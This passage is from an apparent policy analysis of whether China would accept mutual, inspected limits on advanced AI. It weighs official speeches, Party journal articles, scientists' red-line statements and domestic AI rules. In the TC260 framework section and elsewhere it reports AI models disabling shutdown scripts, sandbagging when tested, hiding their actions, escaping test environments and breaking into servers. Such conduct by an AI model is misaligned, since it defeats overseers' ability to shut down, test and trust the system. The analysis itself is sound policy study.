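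Xi was most specific about aid. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. He also promised more AI cooperation with regional groups in Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa and Latin America. He attached no figures or deadlines to preventing loss of control over AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

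On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Li had proposed. The signatories included Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan. ABC News reported that Chinese state media describe the organisation as an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that promotes global AI governance.

That description includes no power to license training runs, count chips, inspect data centres or punish a member. As described, the organisation has far less power than the Coalition Technical Body in the MIRI draft. Meng says both the organisation and the 2023 Initiative are meant to promote safety through openness and by pooling the strength of many countries. A body with that purpose would be more likely to spread models and know-how than to restrict them.

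The organisation's founding is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a cap, because an unwilling government would also have good reasons to found a body that gives China influence over standards and a channel for its aid. Advocates can reply that organisations sometimes gain powers after their founding, and a secretariat in Shanghai could one day support inspections. An article in the organisation's rules that let outsiders examine Chinese training runs would be strong evidence.

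### Where a call to slow down did appear

The *People's Daily* has printed an explicit call to slow down, though it came from a scientist. In an interview of 9 January 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the newspaper's commentator Peng Fei that it would be better to slow the pace a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into a disaster it could not undo. He doubted that the current method of training models on human feedback would work for superintelligence. He also wanted an efficient international body with the power to carry out its decisions, which would be stronger than the Shanghai organisation as state media describe it.

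*China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper, ran excerpts in February under the title *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (Zeng and Peng, 2026). The newspaper added a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

The interview shows that slowing down can be discussed publicly in China, and the leadership would probably have kept the idea out of the Party's main newspaper if it considered it dangerous. But the interview doesn't show that the leadership agrees, and it is unclear who was supposed to slow down. In Peng and Zeng, Peng complained that some developed countries had their foot flat on the accelerator, and Zeng said that developed countries with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent blind development of superintelligence. Chinese readers could easily take this as advice to the United States.

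### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

The strongest official-sounding warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. jacquesthibs reports that the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival.

In English, "intelligence explosion" usually refers to an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same, and intelligence would soon rise far beyond the human level. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

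*Qiushi* uses the phrase 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The standard Chinese term for Good's idea is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), which uses the word for a physical explosion. *Baofa* can mean an eruption, an outbreak or a boom. One contributor to Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), a set of essays in a journal from *Qiushi*'s publisher, uses *baofa* in the looser sense to describe the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's models.

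The warning about human survival is equally grave under either translation, but the translation affects how clearly it points to a particular limit. If the writer meant Good's idea, *Qiushi* was telling Party officials that AI which improves itself could be the source of the danger, and a limit on such work would follow fairly naturally. If the writer meant a sudden surge in AI's abilities, the warning gives less guidance on what to restrict.

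*Qiushi* publishes writers of very different rank. In April 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin used the journal to list the threats facing China, including the technology contest between great powers, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). His remarks on AI were about its use in war. In July the journal published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a tool for people") under a commentary pen name (Wen, 2026). If the November article gave the view of a central Party body, it would come close to a statement of the leadership's line. If it was one scholar's essay, it would show that the editors wanted officials to consider the danger, but little about what the leaders would sign. Without a byline of known authority, it is safer to treat the article as one scholar's essay.

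Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the article contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. These assessments are compatible because Sheehan is comparing the article with earlier language, while the sceptics are asking whether the government will act differently.

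Articles from before and after November support the sceptics. In June, a contributor to Hongqi Wengao described AI as a tool with no consciousness or values of its own. The contributor blamed the panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of how the technology works, and warned that such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgment. Five months later, the same publisher warned officials about threats to human survival. Opinion may have changed quickly, perhaps because of the OpenAI accident, or the publisher may allow a range of views.

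Zhang Hongshi's article came out two weeks after the *Qiushi* warning, and *Qiushi*'s website reposted it. It lists systems going out of control as one risk among several but does not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. Zhang went back to Xi's July speech for authority. As the head of a provincial academy writing about AI safety, he would have had good reason to echo a new line from the leadership if there had been one. This is only modest evidence against a new line, because he may have finished the article before the warning appeared.

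The November article also contains no call to slow down. Such an omission is usually weak evidence when nobody has made an offer, but it is slightly stronger evidence here. The author had just told readers that their survival was at stake, which was an obvious opportunity to recommend slowing down, and Zeng had already recommended it in the *People's Daily*.

The warning still deserves some weight. *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, so the article is less likely than a speech at Davos to be a performance for foreigners. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30 percent of governments willing to accept a mutual, inspected limit would let such a warning appear, and 20 percent of unwilling ones would. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises an initial estimate of 25 percent to about 33 percent. If an unwilling government would publish the warning just as readily as a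 willing one, the estimate stays at 25 percent.

### Groundwork for a treaty, or diplomacy

Advocates of limits see these texts as early steps toward a treaty. Sceptics see them as an effort to win over developing countries and loosen American controls on chips. Both readings fit most of the evidence.

| Evidence | As groundwork for a treaty | As diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about loss of control | Officials are explaining why limits may be necessary | China looks responsible and American companies look reckless |
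| Preference for the UN | A place to turn principles into obligations | A forum where China can count on many supporters |
| Equal right to develop AI | Any limit must bind rich and poor countries alike | An appeal to countries that fear falling behind |
| The Shanghai organisation | An institution that could later monitor a limit | A channel for aid, standards and Chinese technology |
| No cap in any text | Nobody has offered one yet | Beijing doesn't want one |

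The diplomatic reading explains more of the details, including the promises to regional groups, the complaints about security and chips, and Xi's exact language on aid but vague language on control. It also fits the foreign ministry's "fear-mongering" remark of September 2026. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

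Warnings about losing control of AI also appear in writing for officials at home, few of whom need persuading that China is a responsible power, so diplomacy alone doesn't explain them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. The TC260 safety frameworks are part of that preparation. The concern is therefore probably real, at least in parts of the government, though the foreign policy built around it also serves other aims.

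In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Thompson (2026) lists "China won't slow down" as one premise of the compliance objection, in the form Thompson often hears. The official texts make it hard to argue that Beijing has ignored the danger or refuses to discuss rules. They give almost no evidence either way on whether China would slow down, because no official in them accepts a cap or rejects a mutual one. Commentary on the Party's websites leans against halting development in general, but it doesn't address a limit that would also bind the United States.

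The most consistent demand in these texts, from Zhang Jun's speech to Xi's, is for an end to technology barriers, but no official offers to accept limits on AI in return. An American proposal that left every export control in place would be a poor test of China's willingness to accept limits, because Beijing could cite the controls as its reason for refusing and not say what it thought of the limits themselves. Beijing would find that excuse much harder to use if the proposal relaxed some controls in exchange for inspected limits.

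## What Chinese scientists have signed and how close they stand to power

Chinese scientists have asked for much stricter limits than Chinese officials have. Since 2023, some of the country's best-known AI researchers have signed calls for a pause in training, enforceable red lines and a ban on superintelligence. How much this reveals about the leadership depends on the terms of each statement and on whether anyone in power listens to the people who signed it.

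### What they signed

The earliest of these texts was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. MIRI names Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a signatory. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua University dean and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, and their companies went on to build much stronger models.

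Most of the later texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Zhang Ya-Qin started it in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

| Text | What it asked for | Signatories in China include |
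|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training above GPT-4's level | Yi Zeng |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for the risk of extinction | Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| IDAIS, Ditchley (England), October 2023 | Registration, audits, monitoring of large data centres, shutdown of systems that cross red lines | Yao, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, with registration and trade penalties | Yao, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and eight others |
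| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | The same five and seven others |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable global red lines, systems designed to be safe | Fu Ying (Yao and Xue attended) |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until two conditions are met | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng |
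| IDAIS, London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the Ditchley text in English and Chinese. The signatories proposed more than Zhang Jun's "stop button" at the United Nations. They wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release. A regulator with that power could stop a dangerous system before it was finished.

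Only the October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the ban should last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The statement is short and does not specify who would judge the consensus or punish violations. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed. Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compared eight leading developers, five of them American or American-owned. Among their chief executives, only Zhipu's had signed. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

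The texts have not become steadily stricter. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes an appeal about hackers and terrorists, with loss of control mentioned only among the challenges ahead. Governments find it easier to cooperate against terrorists than to restrain themselves, so the London text may win more official support. But it is less relevant to whether China would stop short of superintelligence.

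### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, comes closest to a treaty. It lists five things that AI systems should not do or be able to do.

The red line most relevant to superintelligence is that no AI system should copy or improve itself, or create new systems at least as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and assistance. This rules out recursive self-improvement only when it happens without that human involvement. A company could still use AI to build a stronger AI if its engineers approved and helped with each step.

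Under the rule on power seeking, no system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. A regulator would have to define "unduly" first, because an AI agent that runs a business needs some money and access to other computers.

The rules on weapons and cyberattacks are easier to test. Under them, AI should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Developers may already be close to breaking these rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of biochemical misuse. OpenAI's models showed at least part of the ability that the cyberattack rule forbids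 when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

The last line, on deception, is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. This protects the other lines, because a model that could deceive its testers could pass every test and still be dangerous. At the Shanghai meeting sixteen months later, the scientists warned that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

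For enforcement, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met a global standard, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that in Venice the scientists proposed that developers make this case to their own country's authorities.

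The Beijing statement is still much looser than the MIRI draft. It gives no figure for the thresholds, and its auditors would examine a country's regulations, while MIRI's inspectors would examine data centres. It would also let a developer build a superintelligent system if the developer could show that it would respect all five lines.

How strict the red lines would be depends on the standard of proof. The signatories mention rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. If regulators demanded a proof, the red lines might amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to provide one for a system more intelligent than its examiners. Zeng told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. If good test results were enough, companies could carry on much as they do now.

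### Posts and contacts

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) profiles several of the signatories. Most hold senior posts in state institutions, but their links to the leadership vary.

| Person | Main posts | Known link to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Heads Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences | A public letter from Xi in 2024 |
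| Xue Lan | Heads Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and its Institute for AI International Governance | Outside adviser to the State Council; chaired an advisory body of the science ministry |
| Yi Zeng | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of a national committee on AI governance |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | No government post in his IDAIS profile |

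Xi's letter to Yao is the most direct contact on this list. Xi was replying to a letter from Yao, and he praised Yao's scientific work. The letter shows that Yao is in good standing, but not that Xi has asked for or taken his advice on extinction risk.

Xue is better placed to influence policy. In 2021 the advisory body he chaired published ethical norms for AI, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi used the same words, in English translation, in Shanghai five years later. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, now leads a security centre at Tsinghua. She signed the Beijing and Venice statements too.

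The scientists have also met officials as a group. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that after the Beijing dialogue they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers wrote that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name the officials or report any promise, and as hosts they had good reason to describe the meeting favourably. A similar meeting followed the Shanghai dialogue in 2025.

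For comparison, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon after his company released its R1 model in January 2025. Releasing a successful model seems to have led to access to top leaders at least as quickly as issuing a scientific warning.

Comparing the scientists' texts with the leaders' gives a rough test of influence. In February 2025 several of these experts called for early warning of AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Two months later, the official summary of the Politburo's study session on AI called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and Xi repeated the list in Shanghai in 2026. Singer and colleagues suggest from this evidence that the experts may be influencing the leadership.

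The overlap suggests that the experts had some influence, but the evidence is weak. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already has a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so officials could have taken the terms from there. The experts' more demanding proposals, such as an international audit or a ban on AI that improves itself, have not appeared in Xi's published remarks. Contributors to DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech also doubted that Xi meant the same thing by "human control" as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech had used the idea more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

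### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The experts' biggest institutional success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Fu Ying presented it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The July 2026 version of MIRI's memo dates the association's founding to June 2025, the month of Singer and colleagues' study.

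It is a network of existing bodies. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists eight founders:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two research bodies linked to the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development

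Some of these members test AI models, but the association has no power to license a model, order a test or stop a training run. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's phone number and address were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. Fu said the association had government support, but it is unclear which ministry provided it.

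In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected China to create an institute that would test frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged the resulting association to be "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". The association says it represents China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad, according to a description quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*

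In July 2026 the association held a closed meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including delegates from the United States, Britain and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao opened it by warning about misuse, loss of control and the erosion of human thinking. The participants discussed how to test models and recognise each other's standards. American contact with the association faces an extra obstacle because the US government has put one of its founders, the Beijing Academy, on a trade blacklist.

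The association's wording also changes with its audience. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. More importantly, the English version of its launch document calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems and does not mention thresholds. A threshold could become a legal limit, but a warning leaves a government free to carry on, so the Chinese text is the better one to cite.

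The association matters for a treaty because negotiators would need Chinese counterparts who understand model testing and have permission to discuss it with foreigners, and it has some. But a government unwilling to accept binding limits would also find the association useful. Singer and colleagues think official support for it came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions, and they describe its members' concern about catastrophe as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

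### In the Party's newspapers

Two of these scientists have made their case in the *People's Daily*. The better known is Yi Zeng's call, in a January 2026 interview, to slow down a little. *China Daily* ran excerpts under the title "Better slow than sorry", with a disclaimer. The editors introduced them by citing the October 2025 letter, which they described as a call for a temporary "prohibition" with support from some scientists.

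In Zeng and Peng, Zeng doesn't mention the letter and sets out a way to make superintelligence carefully, although readers could easily conclude that he was endorsing the ban. He describes superintelligence as something like a living being, which might turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". He proposes building safety into its "genes" and helping it develop its own empathy and moral intuition. He adds that creating the first one might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would.

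Zeng also praises China's Global AI Governance Initiative and says it deserves to be promoted worldwide. Because he tied his warning to official policy, a Party newspaper could print it more easily, but readers have more trouble telling how much he disagrees with that policy.

Xue Lan was similarly careful in a *People's Daily* interview at the end of July 2026, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. He called loss of control the most concerning risk of AI and said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't answer directly. He described a stage at which AI would improve itself without engineers, so nobody could know how capable it would become, and said that this stage "must be avoided".

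This is close to the first Beijing red line, and it appeared in the Party's main newspaper under the name of a State Council adviser. It is better evidence than a signature on a foreign website because Xue was speaking to Chinese readers. But he proposed no rule to prevent such self-improvement. He also praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and saw little reason to expect more from the United States.

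### What a signature is worth

Sceptics can point out that the signatories chose themselves. People who already worry about extreme risks organise the dialogues, so the lists are weak evidence of what most Chinese researchers think. The signatures also aren't all independent, because some people signed several texts. Yao signed at least five of the eight in the table above, and Zhang Ya-Qin at least six.

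Few of the signatories could stop a training run. Of the thirteen people from Chinese institutions who signed in Beijing, nine came from universities, research institutes or think tanks. The other four were ByteDance's head of research, the head of the AI safety company RealAI, a telecoms investor and Zhang Peng. Chinese companies take part more readily when they have to commit to less. Employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed as individuals to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that describes itself as "not a policy document".

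Signing also demands little of the signatory, as Zhang Peng's record suggests. He signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 and the call for a ban in 2025, yet in November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The plan might technically respect the red line on self-improvement if people approve and assist each step, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on superintelligence.

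Supporters of limits reply that signing is riskier in China than in California. The state controls the universities where most of the Chinese signatories work, and a scholar who publicly contradicts the Party can lose a job or a public platform. If the leadership considered the idea of a ban on superintelligence unacceptable, it could easily have made that clear to the people promoting it.

Yao's career since October 2025 is the best evidence for this reply. He signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, and nine months later he opened a meeting for an association that claims to represent China. He still heads two parts of Tsinghua, which publicised his signature on the London declaration. He has also given his warnings inside China, saying at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

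This shows that the subject is permitted, but not that the leadership agrees, because an unwilling government would also have reasons to tolerate the signatures. Like the officials' own warnings, they can make China look responsible and American companies look reckless. They also don't contradict official policy very sharply, since Beijing wants AI under human control too. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 95 percent of governments willing to accept a mutual, inspected limit would leave Yao alone, and 80 percent of unwilling ones would. The estimated chance that Beijing is willing would then rise from 25 percent to about 28 percent.

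Publication in state media is somewhat stronger evidence than toleration, because an editor has to choose the article and answer for it. But the *People's Daily* has printed a scientist's wish to slow down a little, which is much milder than the call for a ban that Yao signed. An article there arguing that China should stop if the United States did would be far more informative.

### Chinese experts who disagree

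Other senior Chinese experts reject a slowdown. At the Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen called development "paramount" and said China should not restrict AI "because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not a handful of company heads. Their position is probably closer to the official mainstream than Yao's. In September 2026 the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

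The profession's official bodies take a similar position. In April 2026, the China Computer Federation and other national associations issued a joint initiative on AI governance. China Daily reported that the release announcing it praised China for balancing development and security, the government's own formula.

Critics of limits can overstate this evidence, just as advocates overstate the signatures. The headline *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the speakers in Hong Kong as China's leaders, but Gao and Gong are experts who advise and do not make the decisions. The state news agency gave their remarks no prominence. Its report on the forum's opening day, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"; Xie, 2026), quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary but left out the argument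 about slowing down.

The two camps also disagree less than the headlines suggest. According to Faisal, Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where companies face strict safety requirements. Aviation regulators do not let uncertified aircraft carry passengers. Xue, who moderated the panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. If he is right, a rule like Gao's would have to apply during training, before anyone could be sure that a system had exceeded its limits. Chinese experts would probably resist a general slowdown, but both camps could support a limit on AI that rewrites its own goals or improves itself without human involvement.

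## What domestic AI rules show about the wish for control

The Chinese government can impose the limits on AI that Chinese scientists can only ask for, and it already makes AI companies follow more rules than most of their foreign competitors do. Before a Chinese company offers the public a chatbot, for example, officials check how it answers political questions. Supporters of a treaty can argue that if the Communist Party will not tolerate an uncontrolled chatbot, it should not tolerate an uncontrollable superintelligence, wherever someone builds it. They can add that because Beijing cannot stop American companies by itself, it should welcome an agreement that would.

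The argument can hold even if Chinese leaders don't believe that AI could kill everyone. A leader who worries only about social stability could want the same cap on training as a scientist who worries about extinction, and the cap would work equally well for both. But the argument assumes that the control the Party wants over chatbots resembles the control a treaty would provide, and China's binding rules give little evidence that it does.

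### What a developer must do

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company works out whether the measures apply. They cover services for the public in China, and they exempt models that a company or institute develops but does not offer to the public.
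2. It checks its training data. Staff examine at least 4,000 samples by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The company must drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
3. It tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer, but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.
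4. It files its safety assessment with the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Provincial officials run their own tests and pass the file to the CAC in Beijing.
5. After launch, it must remove illegal output, retrain the model to prevent more of it, and report the case. Inspectors can ask about its data and algorithms, and regulators can suspend the service.

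The thresholds come from a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 and that regulators use to judge applications. It requires questions that cover 31 risks. Eight concern political and other banned content, nine concern discrimination, five concern business misconduct, seven concern the rights of individuals, and two concern unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None concerns a model that deceives its developers, copies itself or resists shutdown.

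Companies take the process seriously. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reported that when Zhipu applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations. Zhipu also said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it in compliance. But the process can lead to approval, and the CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

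Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment has said that Chinese rules focus more on information and data protection than California's new AI law does. The California law requires companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system escapes human control, and on this risk it goes further than China's binding rules.

### What the other rules add

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power. It gives regulators a firmer legal basis for future rules but sets no numerical limits for developers.

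The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety alongside earthquakes, epidemics and cyberattacks as something officials must prepare for. This suggests that someone in the central government takes AI accidents seriously. But an emergency plan covers what to do after something has gone wrong, and people who want to ban superintelligence expect that by then nobody could respond.

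In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reported that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. These guidelines are closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in the 2023 measures.

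| Rule | Who must follow it | What sets it off | Cap on ability or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies with public services | Launch of a service | None |
| National emergency plan, 2025 | Officials | An emergency or the threat of one | None |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Mainly government agencies | Already in force | None; it promises more computing power |
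| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Developers of agents | An agent's behaviour | None reported |
| TC260's safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Nobody is obliged to | A developer's own choice | None |

The exemption for unreleased models matters most for a treaty. The MIRI draft would require a company to get permission before starting a large training run, whereas the 2023 measures allow it to train a model of any size and use it in its own laboratory without filing anything. Recursive self-improvement could happen entirely before a model is released. The "fully self-training" model that jacquesthibs says Zhipu wants would be outside the filing rules until Zhipu offered it to the public.

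Beijing has also had to choose between controlling training and speeding it up. The first draft of the 2023 measures required all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The Star reported that this would have set Chinese companies back by months, because their models learned from foreign sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The final version required a model's output to comply only if the public could see it. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies.

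Critics of a treaty could fairly point out that officials gave up some control here to avoid a delay of months, and that a treaty might require a delay of decades. But the draft would have slowed only Chinese companies while American ones carried on. The episode shows how Beijing feels about falling behind, which a mutual limit is meant to prevent. Regulators also remain interested in training data, and in December 2025 they drafted rules for companion chatbots that again required companies to train only on approved material.

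Censorship and data protection explain most of these rules, so the rules barely change the estimate of how likely China is to accept inspected limits. If 95 percent of governments willing to accept such limits would have made these rules, and 90 percent of unwilling ones would have too, the estimate rises only from 25 to 26 percent.

### Loss of control in TC260's frameworks

The clearest Chinese regulatory writing about AI escaping human control is in the non-binding safety frameworks that TC260 has published every September since 2024.

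TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to implement the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, this was the first time a Chinese AI safety framework had explicitly described such a scenario.

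In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 added a warning that AI may make "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" before seeking power (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also proposed that developers exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. This last proposal would limit what a model can do only in certain subjects, so a model that knew nothing about nerve gas could still be far better than people at designing AI.

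TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026. By then the OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and the danger was no longer only hypothetical. According to Xinhua's official release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. In the preface, TC260 wrote that AI already shows a 自我递归提升的自加速态势, a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch vigilantly for whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, brought the phrase "self-accelerating trend" to English readers as part of an appeal for both countries to slow the race.

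TC260 supported the warning with examples from the industry. Some models had disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others had noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hidden what they had done. At least one had escaped a test environment and entered real systems. TC260 concluded that such behaviour raises new problems for interrupting AI and for trusting safety tests. The examples also weaken the case for the remedy in version 2.0, because a one-click control is of little use against a model that can disable it.

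Yet the chapter on principles opens by making the promotion of AI innovation and development the 第一要务, or "top priority", and the same sentence makes preventing and defusing risks the "starting point and end goal" of governance. Opponents of a treaty could quote the half about innovation against anyone who quotes the preface, but quoting it alone would be misleading. The first numbered principle is similarly balanced, since TC260 wants regulators to tolerate experiments and give new technology room for error, but also to act promptly against risks to human survival.

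TC260 put innovation first in version 1.0 too, and made risk prevention the starting point and goal. Over two years, the warning became much more urgent, but the stated priorities hardly changed. That is modest evidence that the officials and experts behind the framework do not regard recursive self-improvement as a reason to stop development.

Version 3.0 includes separate guidelines for people who develop models and algorithms. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report on the new framework, summarises what TC260 expects of companies in general. They should build safety into every stage from design to retirement, have procedures for finding, locating and dealing with problems, and update their testing as the technology changes. A researcher at a CAC think tank described three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and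 regulators carry out spot checks. None of these measures limits the size of the model a developer can train.

Outside verification and spot checks would be useful under a treaty, but the testing is not ready. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told the broadcaster that China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safeguards. If regulators cannot yet test safeguards routinely, they would find it even harder to certify that a superintelligence was safe. A cap on computation would be easier for them to check, because they would only have to measure the size of a training run.

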